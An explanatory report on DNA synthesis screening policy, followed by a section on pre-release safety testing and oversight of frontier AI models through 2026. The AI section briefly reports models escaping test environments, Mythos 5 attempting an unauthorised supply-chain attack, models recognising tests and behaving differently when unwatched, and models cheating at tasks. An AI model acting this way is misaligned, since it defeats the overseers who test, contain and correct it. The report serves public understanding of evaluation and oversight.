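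Experts still disagree about the size of the risk. Some think laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from instructions, remains a serious barrier. There are also other ways to get a pathogen. But synthesis is a convenient place for a check because, as Chan and colleagues point out, it is where a design becomes a physical molecule, however someone arrived at it.

### How a company screens an order

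*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* divides screening into checks on the customer and checks on the sequence. The usual order is this:

1. The company verifies a new customer's identity and basic legitimacy, then checks the shipping address and payment method for each order.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases, looking for "sequences of concern", which are stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It may also compare the protein that the DNA would encode.
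3. If the software finds a worrying match, a specialist examines it and asks who will use the DNA and why.
4. The company fills the order or refuses it, and reports suspicious requests to the authorities. In the United States, this usually means the FBI.

Few matches come from customers who intend harm. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones, and scientists who study a disease have good reasons to order parts of the organism that causes it. The third step is therefore the most expensive.

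### The industry's protocol

DNA manufacturers had a legal reason to organise. In 2004, Congress made it a crime to produce smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine. Manufacturers worried that filling an innocent-looking order could involve them in a crime that carried a minimum sentence of 25 years.

DNA synthesis companies also had a public relations problem. In 2006, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000 letters, and had it delivered to a house in London. The reporter had taken scientific advice to keep the fragment harmless. Many companies did not screen orders, and those that did reportedly skipped such short pieces because they caused false alarms.

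Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to lobby for better regulation, but it depended on volunteers and became inactive. By 2009, two rival plans for screening orders had emerged. A group of German firms wanted human experts to examine the closest match for each order. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic comparison with a fixed list of dangerous sequences. Their plan was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and critics said many firms were already doing better. GeneArt and DNA2.0 withdrew it within a few months.

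In November 2009, the two companies and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its protocol requires members to compare every gene order with several databases and have an expert review possible pathogens and toxins. They must also screen customers and keep records for eight years. The consortium adopted the more expensive approach without a government order, but the protocol applies only to companies that choose to join.

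### From 200 letters to 50

Eight days later, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance for companies that sold double-stranded DNA at least 200 letters long. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) records that 22 responses arrived during the comment period. Some respondents thought the 200-letter minimum was too short, and others thought it was arbitrary.

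HHS agreed that the 200-letter cutoff was arbitrary. The final guidance told companies to screen double-stranded orders of any length, but kept 200 letters as the search window, the shortest dangerous stretch a company should be able to find inside a longer order. HHS left out oligos because it is harder to build a pathogen from them and screening them would burden their manufacturers more. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) describes consortium members as screening double-stranded orders over 200 letters.

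| Measure | Minimum length, in letters | Material | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft guidance, 2009 | 200 | Double-stranded DNA | Voluntary |
| US guidance, 2010 | 200-letter window, in orders of any length | Double-stranded DNA | Voluntary |
| US guidance, 2023 | 50 | DNA and RNA, single- or double-stranded | Voluntary |
| US framework, 2024 | 200 from April 2025, then 50 from October 2026 | DNA and RNA | Condition of federal funding, withdrawn before the second stage |
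| International standard, 2024 | 50 | Double-stranded DNA | Voluntary |
| US policy, November 2026 | 50 | DNA and RNA | Condition of federal funding, in full force from October 2027 |

The screening window shrank mainly because people could increasingly rebuild a pathogen from fragments. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that the 2010 guidance was written with whole genomes in mind. When HHS asked for comments in 2020, respondents broadly supported a window of 40 to 50 letters and screening oligos too. A short window makes it harder to hide something dangerous, but it also produces more matches with harmless DNA, so screening may require better software and more staff.

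The government chose voluntary guidance partly because it would be easier to update than a law, yet the 200-letter window stayed unchanged for thirteen years. HHS held several meetings about a revision in 2018, then did not take it up again until 2020.

### Which sequences count

Changing the screening length is much easier than deciding which sequences are dangerous. Under the 2010 guidance, a company had to follow up only if the closest match for a sequence came from an organism or toxin that the government already regulated. This "best match" rule avoided many false alarms from genes that regulated organisms share with harmless relatives. It also let companies use the government's list instead of writing their own.

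Some commenters wanted a broader database. HHS replied that nobody could yet compile one using objective criteria. A National Academies study the same year found that scientists could not reliably predict from a sequence whether it would cause disease. By 2023, HHS was willing to include any sequence that contributes to toxicity or disease, even from an unregulated organism, though it admitted that a full database of such sequences might not exist.

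The 2024 framework first covered every sequence unique to a regulated organism. After complaints, officials narrowed this to genes known to contribute to harm. A company could then ignore a gene that a dangerous bacterium uses only for ordinary growth. But biologists don't know what many genes do, so two companies may treat the same unknown gene differently.

### From guidance to a condition of funding

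In 2006, a government advisory board recommended that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screened orders. The White House adopted the idea in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Researchers would buy only from suppliers that declared they complied with the framework, but the government had not set up a way to verify the declarations.

The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump's order on pathogen research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took eighteen months. Epstein and colleagues found that researchers were confused about whether the 2023 guidance still applied. As late as October 2026, Ram (2026) told companies in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the framework's second stage would begin that month, although Epstein and colleagues regarded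 the whole framework as rescinded.

The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must earn certification. They must run every order of 50 letters or more through a screening system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

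*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, collects reactions from biosecurity specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy, but worries that some important terms are vague and that it does not cover orders shorter than 50 letters. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many benchtop machines are already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins.

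NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences and test the suppliers, all "subject to the availability of funding". The 2023 executive order behind the earlier framework had also asked NIST for specifications and the Department of Homeland Security for a way to stress-test screening. Neither agency had finished when Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Testing the test

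Screening can fail by flagging harmless orders or by missing dangerous ones. A company can measure how often it flags harmless orders by screening its ordinary orders. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports a trial of SecureDNA, a free screening system, on more than 150,000 real orders from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. The software matched 0.85 per cent of them to a controlled organism or a human virus. About half of these matches were to unregulated human viruses, which several suppliers had asked to be told about. Another 0.133 per cent of all orders matched harmless sequences from regulated microbes.

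Over 99 per cent of orders therefore passed without trouble, but real orders show little about missed threats, because the sample may not have contained any threats. To measure how often screening misses them, someone has to plant sequences whose correct classification is already known.

One way to compare screening software is to run a shared benchmark set through every company's tool. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* did this with several tools. But people must first agree on the correct result for each sequence. A working group in the industry consortium found in 2024 that unclear government rules made this difficult, especially for genes with unknown functions. By June 2026, its successor, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, had published a plan but no test sets. A benchmark also tests only the software, so it cannot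 show whether an employee would believe a customer's false story.

A standards body can specify what a good procedure includes. In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for synthetic genes that covers screening for harmful sequences of 50 letters or more. It also requires suppliers to identify customers and make sure each order fits what they know about the customer. The standard does not cover single-stranded DNA, and a written standard does not show how well a company follows it.

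A blind audit tests the software and the staff together, because the company thinks the order is real. In the best-known one, published in 2024, Esvelt and two colleagues tried to order disguised DNA of the 1918 influenza virus, a regulated pathogen, from 38 companies. Thirty-six were willing to supply it. Twelve of the companies belonged to the industry consortium.

The consortium called the study misleading, saying that its members had screened the orders correctly and knew they came from prominent MIT laboratories. This is a reasonable objection to taking the result as proof that a stranger could have bought the same DNA. It is weaker evidence that the sequence screening worked, because a company might have trusted the customer without noticing anything unusual in the order. Auditors could test which happened by varying the customer's credentials and inspecting the companies' records afterwards.

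Interviews also suggest that practice varies. In *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) spoke to 18 companies and found that they differed in how sensitive their screening methods were and how they evaluated them. The researchers blamed a lack of standard oversight.

AI has since given companies another reason to keep testing. In October 2025, researchers showed that some AI-designed proteins could get past screening software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the tests were done on computers and did not show that the proteins would be dangerous. The companies updated their software before the study appeared. A certificate based on an old set of known threats may therefore be weak evidence of how a supplier will handle new designs.

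### Keeping the list secret

Outsiders could check a screening system more easily if they could see its list of dangerous sequences. But a complete, annotated list might also help someone choose a weapon, as several people warned when HHS consulted on its 2023 guidance. SecureDNA compares the customer's order with the list while both are encrypted. This also protects the customer's trade secrets, but outside scientists still can't check the list for mistakes.

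Audit results raise a similar problem. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants enough "strategic ambiguity" that a criminal cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

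Confidentiality is hard to combine with certification. Researchers need to know which suppliers they may use, but anyone can see which companies are missing from a public list of certified ones. Government testers could keep individual failures confidential and publish overall results, but outsiders would then have to trust them to make bad suppliers improve. Requiring every supplier to be certified would mostly remove the conflict.

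### Who pays for careful screening

In KPBS (2019), Gronvall explained that the price of genes was falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed, because a possible match takes up a highly paid employee's time. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders and flags 0.85 per cent of them, as SecureDNA did. If each flag costs $200 to investigate, the total is $170,000, or $1.70 per order, even if the screening software is free. That is less than 2 per cent of the price of a $100 gene but about a third of the price of a $5 oligo.

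A company that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, complains that the consortium's protocol is "largely an honor system". In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he asks Congress for enforceable rules that would also apply to his competitors. A funding condition helps because suppliers that ignore it lose a large group of customers. But *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and companies that sell only to private customers have little reason to seek certification.

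Screening rules could also favour large companies over small ones. To limit this, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) recommends independent screening services and public technical standards, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

A bill that Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced in January 2026 would close the gap by making screening compulsory for everyone who sells synthetic DNA in the United States. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would also set up audits and tests with deceptive orders. NTI wants Congress to combine the Senate bill with a separate House bill and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. A future president could revise the November policy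 without Congress.

Some states have acted on their own. California passed a law in 2022 that requires its state university system to buy from suppliers with safeguards, and legislators there and in New York have proposed broader rules. A stricter Maryland bill failed in 2021 after a technology trade group argued for federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws.

Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary and covers suppliers, their customers and makers of benchtop machines. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5 per cent of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. A New Zealand bill would also make screening compulsory, but it has stalled in a dispute over genetically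 modified organisms.

American rules could influence foreign suppliers through the market. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of world purchases. They think rules covering all these buyers could affect roughly half of global orders, since foreign companies would have to screen to keep them as customers. China has no national screening guidance, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, participate in the industry consortium. The market may have less influence elsewhere. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many suppliers, especially in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the problem.

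## Testing AI models before the law requires it

Pre-release testing means evaluating an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before offering it to users. Developers usually find out what a new model can do by giving it tasks once it exists, and it may have skills that no earlier model had. They have no list of known dangers to check it against, whereas a DNA supplier can compare an order with sequences that biologists already know to be dangerous. Companies and governments developed pre-release testing around a series of summits, and at the end of 2026 it was still voluntary in the United States, at least formally.

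### How the testing began

Before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain encouraged the leading companies to publish their safety policies. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, publishing them would show outsiders how companies were carrying out their voluntary commitments and let companies learn from one another. In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts confidential policy talks, mentions a private discussion in preparation for the summit that included Chinese participants and leading AI researchers.

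Britain and the United States both announced government institutes for testing models at the time of the summit. These are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Britain's institute relies on voluntary agreements for early access to models. In its first year, it concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It argued that government testers have expertise in national security risks that private testers lack.

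At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would describe the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without further safeguards, and what the company would do as a model approached them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such frameworks. Each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions.

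### One test cycle

To find out whether its model is good at hacking, a company first has to give testers access. They need enough time and a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would keep them from seeing what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

Outside testers often get very little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it got only four. According to AEF-1, a standard that several testing organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, who said that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

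The testers then measure the model's capabilities. For hacking, they might see whether it can break into a copy of a company network. They may give it software tools and many attempts, since a criminal would use both. Even a model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if it tries 100 times and the attempts are independent. A model that fails every attempt may still be able to do the task, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

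Next, the company compares the results with its threshold. This takes judgement, because a framework may describe a threshold as the ability to break into well-defended systems without help, while the test covers only a few simulated networks. If the model gets into three networks out of ten, someone has to decide whether it has reached the threshold.

A model above the threshold may still go on sale if its safeguards are good enough. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats testing safeguards as a separate kind of test. Testers act as users trying to get harmful information or actions out of the model, which the safeguards are supposed to prevent. If they succeed, the company can strengthen the safeguards and test again, or limit who may use the model.

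Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. During training, the company relies heavily on isolating and monitoring the model. It relies more on the model's own good behaviour as more people get access. Outside testers can influence the release decision but have no vote.

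### The June order and the export controls

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the US government a formal part in this cycle. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) set a 60-day deadline for officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would set the score at which a model became a "covered frontier model" and decide which models had reached it. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose.

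An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days, according to TechTarget. The final order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for AI models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in form, but also as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. Companies with government contracts might find it hard to refuse to take part.

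Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took a much blunter approach, issuing an export control directive that ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

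The letter gave no details of the government's concern, but Anthropic understood that it involved a way around Fable's safeguards. TechCentral reports that Amazon researchers had asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same.

Anthropic was arguing about marginal risk, the danger that a model adds beyond what criminals can already do. A government might reasonably care about the total danger instead, especially if it can act against only one product at a time. No published standard specified which measure to use, so outsiders could not judge whether the ban was justified.

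*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July, nearly three weeks later. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not test for this condition. Anthropic complained that the negotiation had followed no rules or protocol. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a statute to set the process, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

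### Three proposals for a regulator

The government intervened again that summer over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By mid-July, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published proposals for outside testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the proposals.

| | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Sam Altman, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | Federal Aviation Administration | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | International Atomic Energy Agency |
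| Who would run it | A federal agency | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | An international forum led by the United States |
| Power over companies | Could block a release from the first day | Voluntary reviews at first, then a test required for the US market | Certification, with access to frontier models and markets as leverage |

FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI, with independent technical experts and open-source developers on its board. It would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

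At first, companies would voluntarily share their models for up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, models would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. Hassabis did not say who would decide when the tests had worked. Without a defined trigger for the mandatory stage, companies that benefit from the voluntary stage could argue for years that the tests are not ready.

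The proposed body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and drop those that models had mastered. It would consult the AI companies at first, then write its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

The largest gap in Hassabis's proposal is China. He wanted the rules to cover Chinese models but did not explain how an American body would get Chinese companies to submit them for testing. The body could keep a model off the American market, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once a company has published them.

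### The September meetings

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland, in September. They discussed whether the industry could agree on a set of principles, and the Ditchley Foundation ran further confidential talks over the following weeks. The foundation published ten principles on 4 December at a Buckingham Palace reception attended by people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

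Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes the principle that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design". No laboratory could test a model against that wording. The foundation states that the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system, which may have made them easier to agree on. The AI summit in Seoul had produced more concrete promises two years earlier.

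The second meeting was at the White House on 29 September. Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four measures that companies training and deploying frontier models should adopt:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
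- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that it leaves open turning the measures into law. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, so a company could pick a friendly auditor, give it a narrow task and still comply.

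The accord did change the politics of testing. Eastland explains in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", but he attended the White House lunch at which the president endorsed them.

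### Whether the joint body exists

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

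OpenAI had confirmed a project, and anonymous sources had supplied a name and a target date. But on 28 September, Stan (2026) still described SAFA as a plan in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, and no launch announcement seems to have followed by early December.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, says the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private body, which stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected to new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

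SAFA plans to support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out promises they have already made. The organisers had not decided whether it should test models itself. Some thought that CAISI had too few resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to add to them, but how the two would divide the work was unsettled. The organisers expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, although their models could come under the standards later.

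The candidates for chief executive reportedly included Sriram Krishnan. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had already approached him. As a White House adviser, Krishnan had told the Financial Times that there would be no "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs.

### Assessors inside the companies

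Some of the difficulties with outside testing come from how briefly evaluators have access. An evaluator who gets a finished model for four days cannot see how the company trained it or what went wrong along the way. The employee-like access that Amodei promised in September should let evaluators see more of this.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies as part of a business relationship. An assessor in that position could lose sales by writing a harsh report. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict of interest.

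In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would also get employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined area of work. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

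The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because a bank cannot send its examiners away and they work for an agency that can punish it. An AI company invites its assessors and could presumably end the arrangement. METR has acknowledged that its need for unreleased models and free computing power encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power, and that only a legal requirement would change this.

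### Advice on development and incidents

On 12 October, the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which covers the challenges facing frontier developers, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how the institute will develop those practices with industry and others. The institute had spent most of its early effort on testing models. Best practice for development applies before that stage, while a developer can still change how it trains and contains a model.

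Testing itself had also become a hazard, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments. On 1 October, the British institute described changes to the security of its own tests. Later that month, it examined why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain.

American agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these range from watching for unexpected activity to confirming that a model is contained before work resumes. Members of an industry consortium commented on the practices. One of the agencies was CAISI, renamed because Trump had ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

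Britain's influence depends on access that others control. The institute said in September that no organisation outside the United States had been able to use Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October, a British minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

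In November, six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris that commits the companies to allowing some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

### What the tests measure

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it will do for millions of users, but a test shows only what it did in a particular setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, said that researchers have not yet learned to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Agents can use tools, remember earlier work and interact with other agents, and each ability is another source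 of variation in the results.

Tests are a better guide to what a model can do than to how it will behave. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a network, it can probably break into some real ones. But a model that behaves honestly in 1,000 test conversations may still behave differently when it has more power or when a task takes a week. Testers can't create every situation in which a model might misbehave, and the worst ones may be too dangerous to create.

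Models that can recognise a test are harder to evaluate, because repeating the test may only produce the same reassuring results. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but neither helps much if the model leaves that suspicion out of its reasoning.

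Evaluators still think the work is useful. Conrad Stosz of Transluce called test results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Mallen said there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal. This doesn't show that the models are safe, but it makes one of the more frightening explanations for bad behaviour less likely.

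### Thresholds that models outgrow

Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. If a regulator set a hacking threshold at four times the ability of today's best model, a new model would reach it in ten months at the cybersecurity rate. For comparison, the European code of practice took eight months to go from first draft to final text.

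If a regulator leaves the threshold where it is, more and more models will cross it, including cheap ones from small companies, and the testers will need far more staff. That extra work is necessary if the threshold marks a real danger. But if it was only a rough way to pick out the few most advanced models, it will soon include many others.

Hassabis would instead update the benchmarks so that they keep identifying the most advanced models. This keeps the number of models to test manageable, but a model that was dangerous enough to need testing one year could be exempt the next merely because better models existed, even though its ability to attack a hospital had not changed. Defences may have improved in the meantime, but a regulator would have to check.

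Two thresholds might be better, a moving one to decide which models to examine and a fixed one to decide which need safeguards. The June order uses a single classified threshold and does not specify how often the NSA should change it.

Any benefit from restricting a model may also be short-lived. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models with public weights performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A company that withholds a model with a dangerous skill therefore gives defenders roughly half a year to fix the most important weaknesses before people can download a similar one. This could be valuable if defenders use the time, and the June order is meant to help by giving early access to organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

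### Who should decide

Zuckerberg wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. The company knows its model best and can act immediately, without waiting for agreement on a common standard. He also signed the White House accord, which is consistent with this view because each company can carry out the four measures in its own way. The objection is that the company earns money by releasing the model, while other people bear much of the harm if it is dangerous.

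A self-regulator could pay high salaries and update its tests quickly. It would also apply the same rules to competitors, so a cautious company would not lose customers by following them. But Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that comparable international bodies in banking and finance worked because countries or firms that ignored them faced real penalties. Without penalties, he says, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". SAFA's enforcement powers were still undefined in September.

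FINRA and SAFA are both called self-regulators, but the SEC supervises FINRA, while SAFA would have no government supervisor. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. Supervising an AI self-regulator in the same way would therefore require either a new law or oversight by the SEC, a financial regulator, of tests for hacking and biological weapons.

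Supervision also matters for competition law. In 1975, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. SAFA could not easily use that defence, and the head of the Federal Trade Commission had already objected to an exemption for companies that agree to slow down together. Shared rules for running a test or reporting an accident are probably fairly safe, but a joint decision to delay products would be much harder to defend.

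Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams needed for certification, while a start-up might have to hire them. Exempting less capable models would protect most small firms, but not a new company about to catch up with the leaders, which is the competitor the leaders have most reason to fear. Open-source developers have a further problem, because safeguards that depend on monitoring users do not work once people run the model on their own computers.

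Amodei's agency would have the power that SAFA lacks, and its decisions could be open to appeal in court. But it would need Congress to pass a law and fund enough specialists, and companies could lobby it just as they can lobby a private body. If it followed ordinary rulemaking procedures, it might take years to change a threshold that models outgrow in months. Congress could avoid some of this delay by writing the duty to test into law and letting the agency update the tests.

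The June order gave the most important technical decision to the security services. They know more than anyone outside government about foreign hacking, and secrecy makes it harder to train a model to do well on their tests. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch its mistakes. No public criteria exist for choosing the trusted partners, who get a commercial advantage from early access. The article proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance check the NSA's work, because they do not depend on AI companies for money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

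None of these designs would necessarily prevent another sudden ban. Hassabis's body would have tested Fable 5 against a published protocol and handled later flaws through an agreed process, but the government would have kept its export control powers. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned that those powers had become "a standing policy tool" against any company that became inconvenient. Only a law that limits how the government uses those powers would give developers much protection.

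### State and Australian laws

While the federal government relied on voluntary testing, New York, California and Illinois passed laws for large frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law. On 10 November, Australia announced a plan for its own law.

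| | Status in December 2026 | Outside examination | Reporting of serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | Not required | Within 15 days |
| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not required | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Required |
| Australia | Plan only, with no draft bill | Companies would have to allow independent evaluation | "Rapidly", with no deadline yet |

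California and New York require companies to publish their safety frameworks, which turns a promise companies made in Seoul into a legal duty. A company that breaks its published framework can face a fine, but companies still write most of what the frameworks contain, including the thresholds. California also protects whistleblowers, which may matter more than the frameworks because employees are often the first to know when a company has cut a test short.

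Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit. An audit can show whether a company did what it promised, but a yearly schedule fits poorly with models that come out every few months. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. If the models' hacking ability keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about tenfold between those dates.

None of the three laws requires a developer to pass an outside test before each release. The federal government may also override some state rules. In June, the law firm Pillsbury reported on a bipartisan draft bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws.

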